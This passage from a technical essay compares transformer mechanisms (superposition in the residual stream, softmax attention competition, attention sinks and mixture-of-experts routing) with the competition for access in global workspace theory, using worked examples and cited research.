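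In one experiment, the networks had five dimensions for 20 features, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network always stored the five most important features and dropped the other 15. The network with a ReLU did the same when all the features were active at once. When features were usually zero, the ReLU network stored more of them in overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped first, in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. A larger experiment, with 80 features in 20 dimensions, gave much the same results.

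Superposition is useful when features are rarely active, because overlapping directions cause the most error when features are active together. With 20 independent features that are each active 5% of the time, two or more are active in about 26% of cases. If each is active 1% of the time, the figure falls below 2%. The network then benefits from every extra feature it can recover, and the overlap rarely causes errors.

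In a separate experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network a single dimension for two features. The network could drop one feature or store both in opposite directions, one as +1 and the other as −1. If two features stored this way are both fully active, they add up to zero and the network loses both. As the researchers varied how rare the features were and how important the second one was, the best solution changed abruptly from one arrangement to another, which resembles a phase change in physics. Their mathematical analysis showed the same abrupt change. The change is in what a network learns under different training conditions, so it doesn't mean that a trained network lets a feature into the stream all at once or not at all.

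The researchers also measured how much room each feature took up when all were equally important. They defined a feature's dimensionality as follows:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature i. The denominator adds up the squared overlaps of every feature, including i itself, with i's direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each feature in an opposite pair scores 1/2. In the triangle above, each feature scores 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at fractions that correspond to regular shapes, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned.

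These experiments show that training can produce superposition, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results generalise to real networks, and they suspect that the geometric shapes are partly specific to their set-up. The features are also packed much less densely than a language model might need. A pentagon stores 2.5 features per dimension, while a model with a million features in 4,096 dimensions would store about 244 per dimension.

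### The repertoire and the active set

The capacity of the residual stream could mean the size of its repertoire or of its active set. The repertoire is every feature the network has a direction for, whether or not it is in use. The active set is the features present at one position at one moment. Similarly, a person may know 50,000 words but be able to hold only a few unrelated ones in mind at once. In workspace theory, the limit applies to the active set, so a large repertoire is compatible with a limited workspace.

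The repertoire can be very large because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles. The dot product of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions averages zero and is typically about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, in size. 100,000 random directions form about five billion pairs, and the expected number of pairs with a dot product larger than 0.1 in size is less than one.

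Small overlaps add up when many features are active. Suppose the example model has a million features with random directions, and k of them are active with strength 1. A component reads an inactive feature, whose true strength is zero. Each active feature adds a random amount of about 1/64 to the reading, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. These amounts partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of k:

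typical noise = √k / 64

Suppose the component counts a feature as present if its reading is above 0.5. The noise then produces two kinds of error, false detections of inactive features and missed active ones:

| Active features | Typical noise | False detections among a million | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | almost none | almost none |
| 50 | 0.11 | about 3 | almost none |
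| 100 | 0.16 | about 700 | almost none |
| 200 | 0.22 | about 12,000 | about 2 |
| 400 | 0.31 | about 55,000 | about 22 |

With 25 active features, the readings are practically perfect. With 100, the component finds about seven false features for every true one, and with 400 it finds well over a hundred for every true one. The network can still write more features to the stream, but each one slightly increases the noise in every reading, and eventually the component can't distinguish the true features from the false ones.

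The number of false detections depends far less on how many features the network has learned than on how many are active at once. In this example, a network with ten million features instead of one million could keep false detections at about three by reducing the number of active features from 50 to 41.

### A better threshold or a better decoder

The threshold in the example is halfway between the readings for an absent and a present feature, which is a poor choice when nearly all features are absent. With 100 active features, raising it to 0.7 reduces the false detections from about 700 to about four, at the cost of missing about three of the active features. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for layers that compute simple logical functions of their features. With width d, k active features and a repertoire of m, the limit is roughly:

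ln m = d / (2ck)

The maximum number of features a layer can handle is exponential in d/k, so doubling the number of active features, k, reduces that maximum to its square root. The constant c depends on the function, the position of the threshold and how strictly one counts errors. For a logical AND, which is active only when all its inputs are, a threshold at the midpoint makes c four times as large as it needs to be. This reduces the maximum to its fourth root, for example from a trillion features to a thousand. The formula holds in the limit as k grows and d grows faster, so it is only a rough guide for a network of a particular size.

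The example also assumes that a component reads each feature separately, with a single dot product and a threshold. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering signals from few measurements, offers better methods. A decoder can consider all the features together and find the least total activity that adds up to the observed vector. If the directions are random and there is no other noise, a common rule of thumb is that this recovers k active features out of m when the width is more than about 2k × ln(m/k). With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, the decoder could recover about 245 active features exactly, roughly five times as many as the simple readout recovers with three errors.

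Dehaene and Naccache use the logic of compressed sensing when they write that a language model can pack sparse concepts into shared dimensions "without interference". An ideal decoder can recover the concepts without interference if few enough are active. But such a decoder usually needs many rounds of calculation, whereas a neuron in a transformer takes one weighted sum and applies one simple function to it. Several layers together could approximate a better decoder, but the mathematics alone doesn't show that trained language models contain one.

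A residual stream that stores 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, far more than the roughly 5,100 needed to specify which 400 of a million features are active. Almost all the difficulty is in recovering this information quickly enough for the next layer to use it. The limit on how many features can be active at once therefore depends on the components that read the stream as well as on its width.

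### Trained directions and unequal strengths

Training adjusts a network's directions, so they aren't random, and this could raise or lower the limit. Two features that never occur together, such as "the text is in Polish" and "the text is in Portuguese", can use opposite ends of the same direction without causing errors. Features that often occur together need directions that interfere less with each other. Elhage and colleagues saw signs of this adjustment when they stored five features in two dimensions. The features normally formed a regular pentagon, but when one was active more often, the others moved away from it.

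But networks often give related concepts similar directions, which helps them process similar things in similar ways. If "cat" and "dog" overlap by 0.3 instead of 1/64, an active "cat" adds about 19 times as much to the reading for "dog" as a random feature would. The number of features a stream can hold would then depend on how closely related they are, and 50 unrelated features might stay distinct even where ten closely related ones would be confused.

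The noise depends on the sum of the features' squared strengths, so one feature of strength 3 adds as much noise as nine features of strength 1. A strong feature can make weak ones hard to detect even when few are active. A network can make important contents easier to read by writing them more strongly, but doing so makes the readings of all the others less reliable.

The example also covers only one token position. A model with too much to represent at one position could leave some of it at earlier positions, where attention heads can read it. Total storage therefore grows with the length of the text, but the limit on what a feed-forward layer can read in one step stays the same.

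### Limits on computing with many features

The modules in a workspace must also combine stored features into new ones, as when a layer gets Paris from "capital" and "France". This is harder than storage, because the layer must respond to the right combination despite interference in its inputs and outputs.

The 2022 toy models could compute absolute values in superposition, but according to *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), earlier models either did almost no computation or did part of it outside superposition. The 2024 paper constructs a single layer that receives true-or-false features in overlapping directions and computes the AND of every pair. The layer computes many more new features than it has neurons, and its outputs are also in superposition, so another layer can use them. The inputs must be sparse, meaning that few of them are true at once.

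Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of tasks, including pairwise ANDs, a network that computes m features needs at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters. So n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. They also constructed networks that come close to this limit. Merely representing m features can take as few as log m neurons.

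For a million features, with logarithms to base 2, log m is about 20 and √(m log m) is about 4,500. The theorems leave out constant factors, so these aren't exact numbers of neurons, but they show that a network could have room to represent far more features than it could compute. Even so, a layer with 16,384 neurons could compute up to about 19 million features, again ignoring constant factors. This limit applies to how many different features the network can compute, and it doesn't imply that only three or four can be active at a time.

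Researchers haven't settled how much real networks use these possibilities. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats representing and computing as separate problems, with sections on a dispute about compressed computation and on the gap between superposition existing and a network using it. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note by Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), examines how overlapping directions can make a network's weights appear to connect unrelated features. A researcher who sees one feature suppress another in a circuit diagram therefore has to check that the connection does something useful, since it might be a side effect of the overlap.

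### The width and the four tests

The width partly meets the test of scarcity. In the example, a simple readout works well for about 50 active features at one position, and an ideal decoder might recover about 245. Both numbers are small compared with a repertoire of a million, but the test compares the contents of the stage with what the system is processing at the time, and the width doesn't show how much that is. The width sets an upper limit, and a trained model could stay far below it.

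Active features compete to some extent, because each one makes the others harder to read. This is more like the model of working memory in which items share a resource than the one with a fixed number of slots. But the contents usually degrade together, without one prevailing over the others. In the triangle, A and B both fall to half their strength. Two features that point in opposite directions compete more directly. If one has strength 0.9 and the other 0.6, the stream keeps only the difference, so the stronger one reads as 0.3 and the weaker one disappears. But this competition involves only those two features, and training fixed the pairing in advance.

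A layer can add a feature to the stream at any strength, so entry isn't all-or-none, and the noise grows smoothly as more features arrive. The steep rise in false detections between 50 and 100 active features makes all the readings less reliable, whereas ignition admits one particular content. The components that read the stream do have sharp thresholds, but each has its own, so one might detect a feature at a strength of 0.5 and another only at 0.8.

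For the same reason, the stream isn't a shared gate. Later layers all read the same vector, but no common mechanism selects which of its contents they can use. Interference could still look like a gate in an experiment. If the circuits for report and for reasoning read a concept along the same direction, noise in that direction will make both fail together. An experimenter who sees this would need to check whether the network had excluded the concept or whether the concept was still in the stream but hard to read.

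A network could have a limited-capacity stage inside a wide stream if its layers learned to select contents. In their 2023 report, Butlin, Long and their co-authors described two ways to limit the capacity of an artificial workspace. The simpler is to give it few dimensions, though superposition makes this less effective than it sounds. The other is to train a network with loops so that its activity always settles into one of a limited number of stable states. Many starting points then lead to the same state, and the differences between them are lost, however many dimensions the workspace has. A transformer has no such loop within a single position, but successive layers could do something similar over a few steps by strengthening one content and cancelling competing ones. The weights would have to do the selecting, because adding vectors to the stream doesn't favour any of them.

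## Softmax attention as a competition

Layers can add anything to the residual stream, but attention heads read from it selectively. A head's attention weights sum to one, so positions compete for weight, much as contents compete in workspace theory. This competition occurs at every token in every layer.

### How the weights compete

With a query q at the current position, and a key kⱼ and value vⱼ at each position j that it can read, an attention head computes:

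sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

output = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ

Here sⱼ is the score of position j, wⱼ is its weight, and d is the length of the query and key vectors, 128 in the example model. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing just because the vectors are long. The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all positions makes the weights sum to one.

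Suppose three positions have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first position's score rises by 0.1, its weight rises by about 0.024. The second position's weight falls by about 0.018 and the third's by about 0.006.

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that under softmax, an added token always lowers the weight of every token already there, however irrelevant the new token is. It lowers them all in the same proportion, so it can't suppress one without the others. A softmax compares the scores only once and never reduces a position's weight to zero, whereas in the 1998 workspace model, competitors suppress each other over many steps.

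### One leader and many rivals

A simple case shows how large a lead a position needs. Suppose a head reads n positions, and one of them leads all the others, which have equal scores, by a gap of D. The leader's weight is then:

w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−D))

| Gap D | Weight with n = 1,000 | Weight with n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
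| 15 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

If one of n positions scores D higher than each of the others, it gets half the attention weight when D equals the natural logarithm of n − 1, which is 6.9 for 1,000 positions and 11.5 for 100,000. With 100,000 positions and a D of 10, the top position gets about 22,000 times the weight of any other, but the other 99,999 together get 82% of the total.

A token's content can remain detectable even when its attention weight is low. If the other tokens' value vectors point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel in the average, and a later layer may still detect the top-scoring token's value at 18% of its strength. If those vectors share a component, it survives the averaging and can obscure the top-scoring token's value.

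### Dispersion in long texts

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this dilution, which they call dispersion, must eventually happen in any ordinary transformer. A model with a fixed vocabulary can't produce arbitrarily large scores, so the gap between its highest and lowest scores is at most some constant δ. With n positions, no position's weight can exceed e^δ/n, which shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer.

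A small network with a single attention head learned to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. It trained on sets of up to 16 items, and its accuracy fell on larger ones, from 98.6% with 16 items to 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384.

How soon dispersion affects a real model depends on the spread of its scores. When Veličković and colleagues gave Gemma 2B, an open language model from Google, a file of about 4,000 tokens of code, the spread averaged 5.69 across the heads. At that spread, even a single top-scoring token could get at most about 7% of the weight. But the widest spread was 14.78, which is enough for one token to get 99.8%. A head with that spread could still give one token half the weight in a text of 2.6 million tokens. So the theorem doesn't rule out sharp selection by some heads at the lengths people use.

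Several remedies sharpen the softmax. Veličković and colleagues adjusted its temperature, a number that divides all the scores, according to how spread out the weights were. This raised accuracy with 1,024 items only from 53.8% to 57.7%, and they call the method ad hoc. They couldn't set the temperature to zero, which would give all the weight to the highest-scoring item, because in large sets that item is sometimes the wrong one.

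*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) instead multiplies the scores by s × ln n, where s is a number that each head learns. With s = 0.145, a head's scores are unchanged at 1,000 positions and multiplied by 5/3 at 100,000. At 100,000 positions, this raises the weight of a leader with a gap of 10 from 0.18 to 0.99. The weight of a leader with a gap of only 6 falls from 0.29 at 1,000 positions to 0.18 at 100,000. The tipping point stays at a gap of about 1/s, or 6.9, whatever the length. Models trained with this change on sequences of 1,024 tokens could still retrieve key information fairly accurately from texts about ten times as long. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) found that the change helped with almost all the methods of encoding word order that it tested.

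The right amount of sharpening depends on how the rivals' scores are distributed as well as on length. The simple case assumes equal rivals, but *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) counts how many rivals lie within each distance of the leader. Scaling by ln n is right when all the rivals are the same distance behind the leader, but other distributions need more or less scaling. On long texts, Qwen-7B-Chat did best when the scores grew with roughly the second power of ln n or slightly more. A small GPT model trained from scratch learned a scaling closer to the square root of ln n.

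Vasylenko and colleagues replaced softmax with a function called entmax, which gives exactly zero weight to any position whose score falls below a threshold. Adding an irrelevant token can then leave the weights of the other tokens unchanged. After training on sequences of only 64 tokens, their adaptive version reached 95.3% accuracy on a recall task with 65,000 tokens. Sharper attention can also do harm. *SSA* (2025) describes cases in which one very large score takes nearly all the weight, whether or not its token is relevant.

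These remedies sharpen the competition within each head but don't link it to the competition in other heads. Nakanishi's model learned a separate scaling number for each of its 144 heads. When Vasylenko and colleagues let the heads of another small model learn their own scaling, the learned patterns differed markedly between heads.

### How a head can select nothing

Only the differences between scores affect a softmax. A head with 1,000 equally bad matches therefore produces the same weights as a head with 1,000 equally good ones. Because the weights always sum to one, a head assigns its full weight even when nothing is relevant.

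Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that language models put much of their attention weight on the first few tokens of the text, whatever those tokens are. In Llama-2-7B, the heads above the first two layers consistently gave the first token a large share. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks and suggested that the first tokens become sinks because every later position can attend to them.

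To test this, they measured how well Llama-2-13B predicted the text of a book when its key-value cache kept only the latest 1,024 positions. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to 5,158. When the cache kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40, and it rose only to 5.60 when they replaced those four tokens with line breaks. The model needed some tokens at the start of the text to receive attention weight, but their meaning hardly mattered.

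A sink lets a head select nothing if the value the head copies from it is small, or constant enough for later layers to compensate for it. A sink also reduces the competition between other contents. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.9 and content A has 0.1, and content B is then added with the same score as A. A's weight falls only to 0.09, because most of B's weight comes from the sink. Without a sink, A's weight would have fallen from 1 to 0.5.

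Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave heads a more direct way to select nothing. They multiplied each head's output by gate values between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the residual stream at the current position:

gated output = output × sigmoid(x · W)

Here x is the normalised stream, W contains learned weights, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the gate values are near zero, the head adds almost nothing to the stream, whichever positions it attends to. The gate therefore controls how much the head writes, and the softmax determines only which positions it reads. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8% with the gate, and predictions improved slightly.

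Qiu and colleagues also tried sharing the same gate values across all heads in a layer. The first token then received 30.1% of the attention. Perplexity was 5.80, compared with 5.76 for separate gates and 6.03 for no gates, so the shared gate kept most of the improvement in prediction but much less of the reduction in sinks. They concluded that heads benefit from having their own gates. A workspace would need something more like the shared gate, but acting across many layers and on particular contents.

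### Attention as retrieval from memory

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, interpreted attention as retrieval from an associative memory. The networks that John Hopfield described in 1982 store patterns and can complete a damaged one. Given a smudged letter, for example, such a network changes its state step by step until it matches the stored letter most like it. In the 2020 version, each step replaces the state with a weighted average of the stored patterns:

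new state = Σⱼ wⱼ × patternⱼ

The weights are a softmax of β × (state · patternⱼ), where β controls how sharp the softmax is. If the state is a query and the patterns are keys, these are the weights an attention head uses to mix values.

Suppose the memory contains two patterns, A and B, at right angles and each of length 1, and the state starts as 60% A and 40% B. The share of A then changes as follows:

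| Step | β = 8 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The state settles on A with the sharper softmax and moves towards an even blend with the flatter one. For these two patterns, the behaviour changes at β = 2. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that larger memories can settle on a single pattern or on an average of all of them. Larger memories can also settle on an average of a few patterns that resemble each other and differ from the rest.

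At β = 8, a small lead grows over repeated steps until the competing pattern is eliminated, much as in the 1998 model of a workspace. But an attention head takes only one step, and the next layer starts again with different queries and keys. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one step is enough to retrieve one of the patterns if they are well separated. Otherwise, the head outputs a blend of several patterns.

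They also measured how often blending happens in BERT, a language model from 2018 that reads text in both directions. For each head, they counted the positions needed to make up 90% of its attention weight. Many heads in the lower layers needed more than half of all positions. The most selective heads, which were common in the middle layers, needed at most one in 32, which is up to 16 positions in a text of 512 tokens. The proportions may be different in current models, which are much newer and larger, but they show that training doesn't automatically produce heads with a single winner.

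### The case for a competition for access

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) explains the gorilla experiment as a competition for the workspace, in which the task of counting passes gives them priority over the gorilla. Attention has corresponding parts. The query represents what is currently relevant, the keys represent what each position offers, and the weights determine how much of each value enters the residual stream, where every later layer at that position can read it.

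Attention also allows state-dependent selection, because each query is computed from the stream. In "The capital of France is", attention might first add the idea of a capital to the stream at "is". A later head could then use that information to form a query for a country's name, and "France" would get most of the weight.

Softmax attention has less of a counterpart to the process that keeps a content in the workspace. According to *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), Baars held that to stay there, a content needs both strong activation and positive feedback from the modules that receive it. Within a layer, an attention head gets no feedback from the components that use its output. A later layer can fetch the same content again, but only if training has given it weights that do this.

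### Many separate contests

The first objection to this case is that a head selects positions, whereas a workspace selects contents. The stream at one position holds many features, and each head's value vector carries only some of them. In the example model, the value vector has 128 numbers and the stream has 4,096. Training fixes which features a head can copy. If the word "France" has most of the weight in two heads, one may copy the fact that France is a country and the other the fact that the word is a noun.

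Positions can also compete for attention weight when they carry similar information. Suppose two mentions of France each have an attention score 10 higher than those of 998 other positions before the softmax. Each mention gets a weight of 0.49, about half of what it would get as the only mention, but the head still copies information about France with a total weight of 0.98.

The number of contests is a more serious problem. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers with 96 heads each, and every head sets its own attention weights, so there are 9,216 contests per position and over nine million for a text of 1,000 tokens. The Conscious Turing Machine, a formal model of workspace theory that *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* describes, has a single knockout tournament. Candidates meet in pairs, those with higher scores are more likely to advance, and the whole system has one winner.

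In a transformer, a position that receives little attention weight in one head can receive more in another head of the same layer. It can also receive more in a later layer or at the next token, because the key-value cache keeps its keys and values. By contrast, a person who misses a letter during the attentional blink usually can't recover it, because the trace of the letter fades.

The last objection is that the competition in ordinary attention only determines what one position reads. A head adds a weighted mixture of values to the stream at that position, where it joins the outputs of all the other heads. Later layers at that position can read the result, but other positions can't unless their own heads fetch it. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* also describes a design closer to a workspace, in which positions compete to write to a shared store and every position then reads what was selected.

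### Whether the heads agree

The best reply to these objections is that attention heads can select the same content even though each runs its own competition. The brain's workspace has no central component that controls selection either. In the neuronal theory, selection emerges from interactions among many neurons. Similarly, if most heads in the middle layers selected the same content at the same moment, other content would have little influence on later computation.

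Researchers could begin to measure agreement by comparing the weights of two heads, w and u, at the same position:

overlap = Σⱼ min(wⱼ, uⱼ)

The overlap is 1 if the heads divide their weight identically and 0 if they read different positions. Attention sinks would make this number misleading. If two heads each give 0.9 to the first token and 0.1 to different words, their overlap is 0.9, even though they share no position other than the sink. The comparison should therefore leave out the sinks and give less weight to heads that write little to the residual stream. It should compare both the positions that heads read and the features they copy.

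Heads may also overlap because they share general tendencies, such as giving more weight to recent tokens. To allow for this, researchers could measure a baseline overlap between one head's weights in a text and another head's weights in a different text of the same length. Only overlap beyond that baseline would suggest that the heads respond to the same content.

Even strong agreement between heads might have a simple explanation. Each head could be responding separately to the same prominent content, just as the 200 engineers in the control room could all look at the same dial because its needle has jumped, without a shared screen. To test whether the heads' contests are linked, an experimenter would need to raise the attention scores for one piece of content in only some of the heads and see whether the others follow. Only heads in later layers could respond, because heads in the same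 layer compute in parallel and can't influence each other. If those later heads shifted their attention towards the boosted content and away from its rivals, the contests would be linked.

The evidence about differences between heads is indirect. The results on gates and scaling suggest that heads work better when each can set its own strength and sharpness. But these results don't show whether heads select different content, because heads could differ in both strength and sharpness and still select the same content.

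### Attention and the four tests

On scarcity, a single head can be very selective. According to *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026), attention with ln n scaling can concentrate on a limited number of tokens however long the text becomes. But the design doesn't set that number, and a head that finds ten equally good matches reads all ten. If each of the 32 heads in a layer of the example model read a different position, the layer would bring in 32 items at once, and the model's 32 layers would bring in 1,024 in total.

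Attention is the clearest case of rivalry, because more attention to one position within a head always means less for the others. One proposed explanation for transformers' errors on the n-back task, a test of working memory, is that their attention spreads over many positions. Contents compete less than positions do, because a content can gain weight from attention sinks instead of from other contents, and several positions can carry the same content. Some heads also suppress contents by writing against them in the residual stream, which the softmax formula by itself doesn't require.

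Entry is gradual in principle. With one leader and equal rivals, the leader's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the gap between its score and theirs grows by 4.4, whatever the number of positions. With Nakanishi's scaling and the same s as before, that range narrows to 2.6 at 100,000 positions. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an "all-or-nothing" change in a simplified model, but the change becomes a true jump only as the text grows without limit. Entmax can exclude positions completely, but a position just above its threshold gets only a tiny weight. A trained head could still act like a switch if its gaps were nearly always far above or far below the tipping point, so researchers would have to check how those gaps are distributed.

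The architecture has no shared gate, because nothing in it requires other heads to follow one head's selection. Training could still have linked the selections across layers. To demonstrate such a link, an experimenter would need to show that boosting one content makes later heads drop competing contents, and that the model can then no longer report those contents or reason with them.

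## Expert routing compared with specialists competing for a workspace

An attention head with an ordinary softmax gives every position at least a little weight. The router in a mixture-of-experts layer instead selects a few experts for each token, and the others don't run. This resembles the competition among specialists in workspace theory, except that the specialists produce their results before they compete, whereas experts compete for the chance to process a token.

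### From router scores to the residual stream

The experts take the place of a layer's feed-forward block, and the router is usually a single matrix, W. For each token, the layer takes these steps:

1. It multiplies the normalised residual stream, x, by W, which gives one score per expert.
2. It keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest.
3. It applies a softmax to the remaining scores, which gives each chosen expert i a weight gᵢ.
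4. It runs only the chosen experts and computes the weighted sum of their outputs, Eᵢ(x).
5. It adds this sum, y, to the residual stream.

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), over the k chosen experts

Suppose four experts have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and k is 2. The first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Some models apply the softmax to all four scores before discarding two, which gives weights of 0.61 and 0.22. In those models, the layer adds less to the stream when the discarded experts had a larger share of the weight.

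Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, developed this sparse design to give a network more parameters without more computation per token. They placed the experts between the layers of an older type of language model. The largest version in one comparison used four of 4,096 experts at a time and had 24% lower perplexity than models that needed about the same computation. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, applied the idea to transformers and reduced k to one. Earlier researchers had expected a router to need at least two experts per token to learn.

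More recent open-weight models tend to choose several experts from a large pool, and some also have shared experts that run for every token. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, list the settings of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which appear here with those of other models:

| Model | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-Base (2021) | 128 | 1 | 0 |
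| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (2024) | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 128 | 8 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 128 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 384 | 8 | 1 |

Mixtral's router can form 28 pairs of experts, while Qwen3's can form about 1.4 trillion groups of eight. Expert routing remains in use in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses about three billion for each token.

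### Full experts and lasting favourites

The computer processes many tokens together in a batch, and the Switch design limits how many of them each expert can take:

capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 64 tokens, eight experts, one expert per token and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can take 10 tokens. If 14 tokens are routed to the same expert, four of them skip the expert layer, and the residual stream carries them unchanged to the next layer. They are dropped even though the other seven experts have room for 70 tokens and receive only 50. The limit exists because the hardware requires each expert's batch size to be fixed in advance. It also means that a token can be dropped because tokens from an unrelated text have filled the expert, which has no counterpart in workspace theory. Fedus and colleagues found that the layers typically dropped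 fewer than 1% of tokens, and some later models, such as DeepSeek-V3, drop none.

Routers also tend to develop favourites during training. Shazeer and colleagues observed that a favoured expert gets more training, becomes more useful and is then chosen even more often. This resembles the self-amplification in the 1998 workspace model, except that the advantage builds up over many training steps instead of within a moment. Engineers try to prevent it, because experts that rarely run waste parameters. The Switch design adds a penalty to the training objective:

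penalty = α × N × Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α is a small constant, 0.01 in the Switch experiments. With eight experts used equally, the penalty is 0.01. If one expert gets every token with probability close to one, the penalty rises to about 0.08. The penalty discourages the router from favoring the same experts across a batch, but the router can still give one expert a much higher probability than the others for a particular token.

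Balancing can also affect which information the router uses. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) analysed a simplified case in which each token's vector is the sum of a part common to all tokens and a part of its own. They proved that tokens can be spread evenly across experts only if the common part raises every expert's score by about the same amount, so it has no influence on the choice. In gpt-oss-20b, the vectors of different tokens became more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's outputs did not become noticeably more alike, because the router had learned to suppress what the tokens had in common.

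This could weaken the workspace analogy. If information such as a text's topic spread to every position, it would belong to the common part, and a balancing penalty would encourage the router to ignore it. The effect should be weaker when a batch contains many different texts, because their topics differ. The same study found no such suppression in models that balance their experts without a penalty.

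### When experts choose tokens

In 2022, Zhou, Lei and colleagues, in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, reversed the selection. The router still scores every pair of token and expert, but each expert then takes the tokens with the highest scores for it:

tokens per expert = number of tokens × c / number of experts

Here c is the average number of experts per token. With 64 tokens, eight experts and c = 2, each expert takes 16 tokens, so the load is always balanced and no penalty is needed. The model reached the same perplexity as a comparable model with two experts per token in less than half the training steps.

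Different tokens now receive different amounts of processing. In a model with 64 experts, most tokens went to one or two experts, 23% went to three or four, and about 3% went to more than four. Limiting each token to at most two experts reduced average accuracy on 11 language tasks from 84.0% to 83.2%, while a limit of three made no difference.

This version is closer to workspace theory in one respect, because the tokens carry the contents and compete for the specialists. But each expert selects tokens separately, so a layer with 64 experts has 64 separate competitions. A token that many experts choose gets more computation, but its results are no more widely available to later layers than those of other tokens. The method is also hard to use for generating text one token at a time, because an expert's selection may depend on tokens that don't exist yet.

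### What experts specialise in

Researchers looking for experts that specialise in subjects such as medicine or computer code have often found other patterns instead. *Self-Routing* (2026) lists the 20 tokens that each expert received most often across about 4.5 million positions of web text. From the middle layers on, the lists centred on punctuation, function words, numbers and similar groups. Many of these tokens are among the most frequent in any English text, so a list based on raw counts is likely to make experts seem to specialise in grammar.

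How a router assigns text also influences what its experts learn. According to *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), earlier experiments found that routing each token separately often produced shallow specialisation by grammar, while sending a whole text to the same expert encouraged specialisation by subject.

Even when a model routes each token separately, its choice of experts depends on the token's context as well as its identity. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick placed "apple" in an everyday text and in a programming text. The two uses shared most of their experts in the first layer of gpt-oss-20b and fewer in later layers. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a larger effect in a model with very small experts, where 86% of the experts chosen for the same token differed between contexts. Experts' roles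 may also vary with depth. In the examples in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), early experts join pieces of words, middle ones handle grammar, deeper ones supply knowledge of a subject, and late ones enforce formatting.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested whether each expert has a single subject. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break the residual stream into interpretable features, to find the 20 features that best predicted the use of each expert. They then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If each expert had one subject, its features would all fall into one group, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6 groups. The average was 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a late layer of OLMoE, another open-weight model. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than random ones, but they cover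 many subjects.

They suggest two reasons for this. Features that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, just as they can share directions in the residual stream. Load balancing may also spread text on one subject across many experts. If a small batch contains mostly medical text, the only way to use all the experts evenly is to send medical tokens to all of them.

Differences between subjects are easier to see in the neurons inside the experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, gave six models texts from areas such as mathematics, medicine and code. They measured each neuron's contribution, taking its expert's router weight into account, and selected the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples from the same area shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different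 areas and 6.25% expected by chance. Task format also mattered. Multiple-choice and free-text versions of similar material shared only about 35% of their selected neurons, averaged over four selection rates.

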